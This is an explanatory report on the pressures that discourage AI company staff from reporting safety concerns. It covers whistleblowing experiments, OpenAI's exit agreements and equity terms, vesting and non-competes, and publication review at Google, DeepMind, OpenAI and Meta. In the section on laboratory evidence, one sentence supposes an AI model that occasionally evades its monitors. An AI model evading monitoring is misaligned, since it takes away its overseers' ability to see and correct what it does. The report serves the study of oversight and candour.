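Much of what an AI safety tester has to report is bad news that involves no wrongdoing, such as a model failing a test. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser studied how people pass on good and bad news in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). Participants learned that someone else in the experiment should phone home about either good or bad news. Participants passed on the good news more readily and more fully. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, short for keeping "mum about undesirable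 messages".

Later researchers asked whether people who hesitate to give bad news are protecting the recipient, themselves or their image. In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), Bond and Anderson had students tell another person how he or she had done in a test. Students whom the other person could see took about twice as long to announce a failure as a success, but students who were hidden did not. This suggests that much of the hesitation is a display for the recipient.

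People have some reason to fear delivering bad news. In eleven experiments published as *Shooting the Messenger* (2019), John, Blunden and Liu found that people dislike those who bring it, even when the news came from a random draw the messenger did not influence.

If AI testers feel the same reluctance, a company could avoid part of the problem by automatically recording every test result where several people will see it. Nobody would then have to give the manager bad news in person, though someone would still have to explain what an ambiguous result means.

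### Rewards, fines and public judgement

Economists have run most of the experiments on incentives, usually with games played for small sums. In Schmolke and Utikal (2016), an insider could report another participant's misconduct to an authority. Rewards for reporting, fines for staying silent and even a simple instruction to report each increased reporting, and fines worked best. Insiders harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than those who were unaffected or profited.

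This suggests that AI employees who own shares will report less. But in another experiment, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that sharing profits can encourage people to report colleagues who shirk. Owning shares might therefore make staff more willing to report a lazy colleague but less willing to report a dangerous product that sells.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied how rewards interact with public opinion. They divided 471 students in California into small firms and "members of the public". Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first did team-building tasks together. The manager could then break the law, which brought the firm money but took a dollar from each of six members of the public. An employee who reported this paid $2.50, and the manager lost $7. In some sessions the employee received a $5 reward for reporting, and in some,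 members of the public could send the employee a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money.

| Incentive for the employee | Would report, public unaware of its loss | Would report, public aware of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no messages | 19% | 23% |
| Reward, no messages | 59% | 21% |
| Messages, no reward | 9% | 18% |
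| Reward and messages | 40% | 57% |

Rewards increased reporting in three of the four comparisons. They made no difference when the public knew about the harm but could not send messages, and the researchers could only speculate about why. The researchers had expected that paying whistleblowers might make the public's approval less of an incentive, but found no sign of this.

The prospect of messages tended to discourage reporting when the public did not know it had been harmed. If this carries over to AI, exposure would most deter employees who want to report technical dangers that the public finds hard to understand, such as a loss of monitorability. Confidential channels would matter more to them than to someone reporting an obvious fraud.

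The experiment also contains some evidence about loyalty. Employees whose team had done well relative to their own performance in the earlier tasks were less willing to report the manager. Butler and colleagues suggest that these employees felt indebted to their teammates.

Only 206 of the students played employees, about 26 for each figure in the table, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The employees also stated in advance what they would do if the manager broke the law, and only about 8% of managers broke it. Relying on these statements is a weakness because people in Amsterdam predicted their own behaviour badly, although here the employees' answers could cost them money.

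Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that "prosocial" rewards, which bring the whistleblower no personal profit, also increased reporting and motivated people no less than cash did.

### Protection and false reports

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested what happens when the law forbids employers to dismiss people who report them. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could gain money by harming a third party. An employee saw whether the employer had done so and could ask a prosecutor to investigate, even if the employer was innocent. The prosecutor saw the request but not what the employer had done, and lost money by investigating an innocent employer. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee.

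Half of the employees were less productive than the person who would replace them, so the employer had a financial reason to dismiss them anyway. In one version of the game, any report protected the employee's job, while in another, a report protected it only if an investigation confirmed the wrongdoing.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
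| Wrongdoing reported by less productive employees | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Wrongdoing reported by more productive employees | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Innocent employers reported by less productive employees | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Innocent employers reported by more productive employees | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

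Protection led employees to report far more wrongdoing, as intended. But false reports also rose sharply, especially among employees who expected to lose their jobs, and prosecutors responded by investigating a smaller share of reports. Without protection, more productive employees reported 64% of wrongdoing and prosecutors investigated 93% of reports, so about 60% of wrongdoing was both reported and investigated. With protection for any report, that figure was 58%. Across all employees, the share of wrongdoing that went undetected rose from 29% to 38%. Protection did not improve employers' behaviour.

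In terms of the reporting model, protection reduced both the chance of retaliation and the chance that a report would work. False reports do not fully explain the second effect, because when employees had to be right to gain protection, reports were more likely to be true than with no protection, yet prosecutors still investigated fewer of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate reports simply because the law protects the people who make them.

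They do not recommend limiting protection to employees whom an investigation proves right, because proof can take years and the employee may be out of work in the meantime. They also think false reports would be rarer in real life, where making one can damage a person's career, than in the game, where it carried no penalty.

Employers in the game also retaliated at their own expense. When employees had no protection, employers dismissed 30% of the more productive ones who reported, compared with 1% of those who kept quiet, even though a replacement would earn them less. A valuable researcher therefore can't assume that a company will put its financial interest ahead of retaliation.

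A further version removed the financial reason to dismiss less productive employees. Protection then roughly doubled the reporting rate, to more than 90%, and slightly reduced wrongdoing. Prosecutors again investigated 65% of reports, down from 94%.

### From the laboratory to an AI company

The participants in the Hamburg game earned about €21 each for more than two hours, and nobody lost a real job. An AI researcher may risk millions of dollars in shares, a visa or a place in a small profession, so these games probably understate how far fear discourages reporting. They probably also understate the effect of loyalty, because working with two strangers to guess who painted a picture creates some team spirit, but much less than working alongside the same people for years.

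Other differences could make AI researchers more likely to speak up. The students in Palermo had a few minutes alone to decide whether to defy a confident scientist, whereas an AI researcher can take weeks, consult a lawyer and find out what colleagues think. Some researchers also joined their company to work on safety. The 9% reporting rate in Amsterdam is not a reliable estimate of how many AI employees would report, and the true share could be higher or lower.

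The most serious difference is that the wrongdoing in these experiments was obvious. The experimenter in Palermo told students that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety. Employees in the Hamburg game knew for certain whether their employer had misbehaved, and an investigation always revealed the truth. Someone who finds that an AI model occasionally evades its monitors may not know whether the behaviour is a serious danger or a quirk of the test, and a manager who disagrees may be sincere and well informed. Two competent investigators could study the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

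## Contracts, pay and promotion in AI companies

OpenAI's exit agreement is the best-documented example of what AI researchers can lose under their contracts, because former employees gave the company's paperwork to the news site Vox in May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Many employers use non-disparagement clauses, but this one had unusual terms. Piper wrote, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares or share-like units they had already earned.

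A second Vox report, on 22 May, showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees. In a letter, the company told them to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

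Another employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him papers in which it threatened instead to bar him from future share sales unless he signed. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so he would have kept his units but had little prospect of selling them.

The founding documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity gave that company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero and to decide who could sell units.

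An employer may want such an agreement because a release protects it from lawsuits and a promise not to criticise can spare both sides a public quarrel. But employers normally pay for these promises, for example with severance money, whereas OpenAI offered leavers only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

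*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes part of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Signatories agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban appeared to cover true statements as well as lies, since a true statement can also be disparaging. Anyone who broke it would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The post also interprets a clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships as a ban on almost anything that might harm its business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing those relationships.

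### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's response

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Engadget's *Sam Altman is ‘embarrassed’ that OpenAI threatened to revoke equity* (2024) quotes his estimate that the shares made up "about 85 percent of my family's net worth at least". He wrote about the shares as money he had already lost. A few weeks later, he and others signed the Right to Warn letter.

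Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 18 May in response that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that OpenAI had never taken any back. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then published the holding company's documents, which Altman had signed in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter containing the 60-day condition. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

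Altman's signature proves that he had the opportunity to know about the terms, but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. If that is right, Kokotajlo never lost his units, although he had good reason to expect to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism and removing the ban from future exit papers.

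OpenAI made an exception for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The exception is defensible because cancelling a mutual agreement would also remove the employee's protection. But OpenAI did not say how many people had such an agreement.

The terms of the release also varied. Some former staff received an email stating that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Another person's email released them only from the non-disparagement clause and the ban on recruiting former colleagues. One recipient pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email from OpenAI was unclear.

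### Whether the agreement silenced people

The documents show that OpenAI gave its former staff a strong incentive to keep quiet, but not how many people withheld something because of the agreement.

The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement. The figure is based on an incomplete list of former staff, and several people on the list later said they had never signed, so it is an estimate of how many people the agreement could have affected.

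Some former employees described their experience in comments under the post. One, who later worked with METR, had signed the agreement but could not recall the thought of financial penalties ever influencing them. Signing had probably had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping promises so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information.

The same commenter thought other pressures discouraged safety criticism more than non-disparagement clauses did. Confidentiality agreements already cover anything a person learns inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism relies on public information. Companies can also become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

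Another former employee wanted to announce that OpenAI had released them from their agreement, then noticed that they might still be forbidden to mention it. They said nothing publicly until the company gave permission. This is direct evidence of silence about the agreement, but not about a danger.

A few comments cannot settle how common either experience was. People who felt most constrained were probably also the least likely to comment.

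The ban on mentioning the agreement also misled outsiders. Like the investors in Dye's model, they could not tell whether OpenAI's former staff were silent because they had no criticisms or because they had promised not to voice them. The post therefore asked everyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly reported being released, too few for anyone to conclude much about the rest.

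### Exit terms since 2024

Anthropic reviewed its agreements in the summer of 2024. It said it had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It began removing them that June. When a critic asked whether some of these agreements had been secret, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company did not claim otherwise (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, though Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements.

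AI companies do not routinely publish their exit agreements, so the best evidence about 2026 is what staff feel able to say. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Tomek Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI when he wrote it, said he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that it allowed him to say so. Few would have expected such a post from an OpenAI employee in early 2024.

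Disputes have since shifted towards confidentiality. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a colleague over their handling of sensitive information, the three asked the company in an open letter to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits.

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders explained their strictness by saying that the company cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". They also promised to keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith. Even so, a confidentiality rule with unclear limits can discourage more speech than it forbids, because cautious employees will avoid saying anything that might break it.

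### What a researcher forfeits by leaving

Most of the money that keeps researchers in their jobs comes through an ordinary arrangement called vesting. A company promises a new employee a grant of shares, which the employee earns in instalments, typically over four years. Traditionally, the first quarter of the grant vests only at the end of the first year. Start-ups have used this waiting period, called the "cliff", for decades to keep staff, as Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* explains.

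Suppose a researcher joins with a share grant worth $4 million that vests over four years, and the share price triples in the first two. Half of the shares have vested and are now worth $6 million. The researcher would forfeit the other half, also worth $6 million, by leaving. Staying would earn another $250,000 a month at the current price.

| What the researcher does | Amount lost or at risk |
|---|---|
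| Leaves after two years for a rival that replaces the unvested shares | Nothing |
| Leaves after two years for a job that comes without shares | $6 million |
| Does so and criticises the company, whose share price falls by 10% | $6.6 million |
| Does so and refuses to sign an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one | $12 million |
| Waits a third year, with no change in price, then leaves for a job without shares | $3 million |

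OpenAI's valuation has recently grown by much more than a factor of three. Investors valued the company at about $80 billion in May 2024 and $852 billion in 2026, although part of the increase is new money they invested.

Vesting makes some departures far more expensive than others. A researcher who moves to a competitor may lose nothing, because the competitor can offer a grant that replaces the lost shares. One who leaves for a nonprofit, a regulator or a university usually cannot recover them. Vesting therefore favours moves to companies with similar secrets over jobs from which people can criticise the industry most freely.

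Vesting also encourages delay. A researcher who is worried but unsure can always wait another month, see more evidence and earn another $250,000. Colleagues can't tell whether the researcher is waiting for good reasons or for the money, and the researcher may not be able to either.

Competition for staff has led some AI companies to loosen the vesting cliff, the period employees must work before they receive any shares. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI shortened its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December. xAI made a similar change between those dates. According to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), OpenAI's stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without worrying that they would be dismissed before receiving any shares.

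Immediate vesting could also help a newcomer who reports an unwelcome test result. In the example, someone dismissed after eleven months would get no shares under the old twelve-month cliff, but about $917,000 of shares, valued at their original price, if vesting began at once.

Anthropic still had a six-month vesting cliff in 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned that September over fears about AI safety. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon's decision shows that unvested equity does not keep everyone from leaving, but he had worked toward his grant for far less time than a colleague midway through a four-year schedule.

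### Who may sell, and when

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company itself buy shares from employees. The company sets the rules of the sale, and it has legitimate reasons to, since it needs to know who owns its shares and wants to retain staff. This control also gives it power over people who have already left.

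OpenAI used to give former employees worse terms for selling their shares than current ones. In at least two sales, former staff could sell $2 million of shares each while current staff could sell $10 million, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The researcher in the example, with $6 million of vested shares, could have sold them all in one sale as an employee but would have needed three after leaving. Former staff also typically had to sell months later than current staff, and OpenAI excluded those who had joined competitors.

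In June 2024 OpenAI gave current and former staff the same limit on share sales and let people who worked for competitors take part again. It also promised not to enforce a clause that let it buy back anyone's shares at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Current staff kept priority if people want to sell more shares than investors want to buy. Fortune (2024) reported that this priority applied again in a sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024. Sellers also had to have received their units more than two years earlier.

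The sums have since become much larger. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* describes a further sale in 2026 in which OpenAI itself bought the shares.

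These sales could make staff either more or less willing to speak. A researcher with $30 million in the bank can afford to lose a job, and the employer cannot take that money back by excluding them from the next sale. A colleague who joined eighteen months ago may be as wealthy on paper but, under a two-year rule, cannot yet sell anything. The same company may therefore have some employees who are almost immune to financial pressure and others who are very exposed to it, and it would be useful to know which group runs the safety tests.

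Companies can also restrict what people do with shares they do not want to keep. The commenter who later worked with METR wanted to give OpenAI shares away, but the company did not allow it, so in 2021 the commenter made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of them. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that OpenAI held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and then paused them, which frustrated current and former staff. Donating shares is one way for a safety researcher to remove a conflict of interest without resigning, so it would make sense for companies to let safety staff donate shares at any time.

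### Retention awards and non-competes

A retention award is extra pay for staying until a set date. OpenAI gave some staff one-time bonuses in August 2025, a few worth millions of dollars, while Meta was offering top researchers packages of up to $300 million. The effect of a bonus on candour depends on its terms. Cash that employees keep whatever happens makes it easier for them to leave, but a bonus that the company pays in instalments or can demand back discourages leaving, as unvested shares do.

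Non-compete clauses restrict where people can work next. Californian law voids almost all of them, so they matter more elsewhere, including in London, where Google DeepMind is headquartered. DeepMind staff working on major projects such as the Gemini models often face six-month restrictions, and senior researchers may face a year, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some spend this period on garden leave, receiving full pay but unable to work for anyone else.

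Google says it uses non-competes selectively, because the work is sensitive. Its concern is reasonable, since a researcher who knows which expensive experiments failed could save a rival months of work without copying a document. A confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce against knowledge in someone's head, whereas a non-compete delays the researcher's move and gives that knowledge time to go out of date.

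The salary also does not make up for everything a researcher loses by waiting. One former DeepMind employee said of having to wait a year, "That's forever in AI". Someone on garden leave usually remains an employee, with duties of loyalty and confidentiality, so a person who resigned over a dangerous model might have to wait months before criticising the company freely. By then the model may already be on sale. This is an inference from how garden leave works, and does not show that DeepMind has used it to delay a warning.

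### Promotion and credit

AI companies publish little about how they choose whom to promote, so the evidence is mostly indirect. DeepMind's priorities offer some clues. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, found that the company had organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini. One former engineer told her that people who thought they were joining a research laboratory had "suddenly" been asked to build products.

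A manager deciding on promotions at a large AI company can easily recognise a successful launch or a higher benchmark score. But hundreds of people may have contributed to either, so the manager also has to rely on senior colleagues to say who did the important work. A researcher who annoys those colleagues can lose credit even if nobody decides to retaliate.

Safety work fits this system less well, because nobody can count the accidents that a good test prevented. A company does need safety results before a launch, and the people who produce them can claim a share of the success. But this rewards them more for finishing the evaluation on time than for finding a reason to postpone the launch.

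Publication gives researchers credit that their employer does not control. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lists 29 authors. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of technical staff, used that list to work out that 13 of them had since left DeepMind, and rivals could use the same list to find recruits. No comparable public list exists for the design of GPT-6 Astra. The people who designed it can describe their role only in general terms, and a new employer can check their account only by asking their managers or colleagues.

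Secrecy makes researchers depend more on good relations with the people they might have to report. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, has warned staff at AI companies to think carefully about what they work on, because a company can fire them at any time and break its commitments about how it will use their research.

Zeki's analysts think DeepMind lost some of its appeal to researchers when it tightened its publication rules. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. The ratio fell as the rules tightened, but staff also told Nolan about rivals' cash offers and the attraction of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which also guards its model architectures closely, though many of them would have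 been better off at a university if freedom to publish had been their main concern.

### Residencies and fellowships

Many newcomers enter AI research through a residency or fellowship, a temporary paid post in which they work on a project under an experienced researcher. OpenAI designed its six-month residency to offer people from other fields a route to a permanent job. Anthropic announced a six-month fellowship for safety researchers in 2024. Such programmes let people change career without another degree, and let the host see how they work before hiring them.

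The example of the four-year grant does not apply to newcomers, who have little equity to lose. They risk losing the job they hope to get. Suppose a resident thinks that a permanent offer is 60% likely, and that it would be worth $2 million more than their next best option. If challenging the supervisor's favourite result would lower the chance to 40%, the challenge costs the resident $400,000 on average. That sum appears in no contract, and the supervisor may not notice that they have become less enthusiastic about the resident.

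The supervisor's reference matters even if the resident applies elsewhere. After a few months in the field, a newcomer may know only one or two people who can vouch for their work, and a lukewarm letter from one of them is hard to overcome. An established researcher with twenty former collaborators risks less by falling out with one of them. Residents from abroad may also need an offer of a permanent job to stay in the country.

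The fixed term adds time pressure. Someone who finds a troubling result in the fifth month of six may have to choose between investigating it and finishing the project the host will judge them on. If they leave before confirming the result, they lose access to the models and records they would need to do so.

A host organisation's control over publication depends largely on whether the project uses its unreleased models or private code. If it does, the host has a legitimate reason to review the paper, and if it refuses publication, the newcomer can be left with neither a paper nor an explanation for the gap in their record. The original design of Anthropic's fellowship avoided much of this problem by having fellows work mainly with public models and aim to produce a public paper. Other researchers can repeat experiments on public models without Anthropic's permission. However, fellows who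 use only public models are less likely to discover a danger in an unreleased one.

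## How AI organisations decide which findings to publish

Researchers at large AI companies usually need permission to publish. In a publication review, managers and other staff approve a paper, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. Any company with trade secrets needs some such check, which can also catch errors and personal data. But companies do not normally list the papers they refuse, so most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from leaks, lawsuits and people who left unhappily. These sources probably exaggerate how often reviews end in disputes, because people have little reason to leak routine approvals.

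### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google's standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In 2020 the company added a second review for "sensitive topics", which three employees said began in June. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis, China, the oil industry or bias in its own services. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report based on internal documents and interviews, describes at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light.

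In one case, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had warned that these systems could spread disinformation and produce unfair results. The published version says they can promote accurate information and fairness. The researchers also removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube.

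Google let another paper keep its finding that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than a hundred emails with reviewers, the authors removed a discussion of how this might break copyright or privacy law. Other scientists could still test the finding, and lawyers could work out its legal consequences. Readers of the recommendation paper could not assess its warning, because the warning itself had been removed.

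Google declined to comment on the report. According to its internal pages, seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Jeff Dean, the senior vice-president in charge of research, said that Google's staff had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, but that figure does not show how many had been softened in review.

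### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several others, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. They argued that ever larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from training data too large for anyone to inspect, and could harm marginalised groups.

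Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She replied with conditions for staying and offered to agree a leaving date if Google could not meet them. Google ended her employment at once, in early December. Gebru says the company fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation and brought the date forward.

Dean defended the decision by saying that the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on reducing the harms it described. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held a paper that criticised one of its main technologies to a stricter standard than others. Reuters could not establish whether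 the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared at a conference in March 2021 and became one of the most widely discussed papers in the field. Google had little power to stop it because Emily Bender, one of its co-authors, did not work there. Researchers who write only with colleagues at the same company don't have this protection.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

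Google merged Google Brain, the research group that Dean had led, with DeepMind in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the combined organisation had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that authors obtain several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind's management imposed the embargoes and refused some papers altogether. These accounts and several others all repeat the Financial Times story, so they do not independently confirm it.

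The embargo mostly concerned capability findings, and the commercial reason for it is clear. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current DeepMind researcher who told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". A six-month delay is long in AI, but an embargoed paper does eventually reach other scientists.

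Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more troubling claim by DeepMind's scientists that the company held back research in which Google's models performed worse than others, as well as research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Comparing two products that anyone can buy gives away no trade secret. Outsiders can also make the same comparison, so withholding it protects Google only until they do, but they cannot make it for an unreleased model.

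DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave other developers time to fix the flaws before publication. This practice would explain a delay in publishing a paper about a flaw in ChatGPT, but not a decision to withhold one about Gemini's poor results.

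### What counts of papers can show

In principle, stricter rules should reduce the number of papers a company publishes. Before the changes, DeepMind was one of the most influential publishers in the field. Sifted cites an analysis by the search company Zeta Alpha that attributed 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022 to DeepMind. But citation counts respond slowly, because papers take years to collect citations and a company can keep a high share with a few famous papers.

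*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them, about 12%, as work on safety and reliability. The companies' papers increasingly dealt with aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. The study also found little work on medical and financial uses or on persuasive and addictive features.

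One would expect this pattern if companies avoided research that might reflect badly on a product already on sale, but also if they had hired people who care most about alignment. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024) faced the same ambiguity in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches, and found two further approaches on which the companies had published nothing. Such a gap may mean that nobody did the work, or that somebody did it and could not publish.

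Neither study could count the research that companies finished and withheld. An invented example shows how much this matters.

| | Studies finished | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Company does less research | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Company does more research but publishes no more | 150 | 50 | 100 |

In the second row, the number of papers falls by 40%, although the company is as willing to publish as before. In the third row, the company withholds twice as much, but the number of papers does not change.

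An embargo can also distort publication counts. If a company that publishes 100 papers a year, spread evenly, starts delaying each one by six months, it will publish 50 in the first year and 100 in the next. Someone who looked only at the first year might think it had suppressed half its research.

An organisation may publish fewer papers because its researchers have moved to other work. In July 2026, the Financial Times found that DeepMind had within the past year reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. People who move to product teams write fewer papers even if nobody stops them from publishing. Companies also put some results in system cards and blog posts, which databases of academic papers often miss.

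Better evidence would come from the reviews themselves. If a company reported how many papers its staff submitted and how many it approved, delayed or refused, outsiders could see whether the refusal rate was rising. They could learn more if an independent reader checked whether reviewers refused unfavourable results more often than flattering ones.

### OpenAI's economic research

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 over limits on what his team could publish. In December, WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about releasing negative findings, such as evidence on how many jobs AI might replace, and that at least one other member of the team had left. WIRED's sources had seen Cunningham's farewell message. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises the message as describing a tension between serious research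 and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives a stronger version, in which he said the team had more or less become that arm.

According to Gizmodo, the economists worked under Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Lehane made his name handling political crises for President Clinton. Someone in his job is supposed to worry about how a finding will look, and would have to be unusually detached to judge it only on its merits. The arrangement gave OpenAI the opportunity to suppress findings, but it is not evidence that Lehane blocked any particular study.

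OpenAI told WIRED that it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. In an internal message, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI releases AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes as well as study them. This is a reasonable argument for working on solutions, but it does not explain why the company should hold back a finding until it has a solution.

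OpenAI did publish some of Cunningham's work. His staff profile at METR, the evaluator he later joined, mentions research he co-wrote on how people use ChatGPT (*Tom Cunningham*). After he left, the company also published its economists' unwelcome 2026 estimate that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, which National Review reported in *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, which contains the estimate, promises to share such data widely. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* reported a more comforting conclusion from the same study, that reorganisation or expansion is more likely than outright job losses for some of the jobs it examined.

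OpenAI released the 18% figure, which a company determined to hide bad news about jobs would probably not have done. But it did so after the criticism in the press, so the release is poor evidence of what it would have published in 2025. Neither side has made public a paper that OpenAI refused to publish.

Research can also go unpublished because too many people have to approve it. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, wrote when he left that the company's outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles" that he struggled to publish on everything that mattered to him. If, for example, five reviewers each object to one paper in ten, independently of one another, 41% of papers will meet at least one objection, even though no reviewer would think they were censoring research.

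### Meta's research on harm to users

There is far more evidence for the allegations against Meta, because lawsuits forced the company to hand over internal documents. The allegations concern social media and virtual reality, but Meta also develops frontier AI. The senators who investigated the allegations asked for its research on how generative AI affects children.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal research from Meta, including studies of Instagram's effect on teenagers. Six current and former researchers told Congress in 2025 that Meta had responded by tightening its control over such work. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2025) describes a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Meta also advised researchers to avoid words like "illegal", according to AFP's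 *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025).

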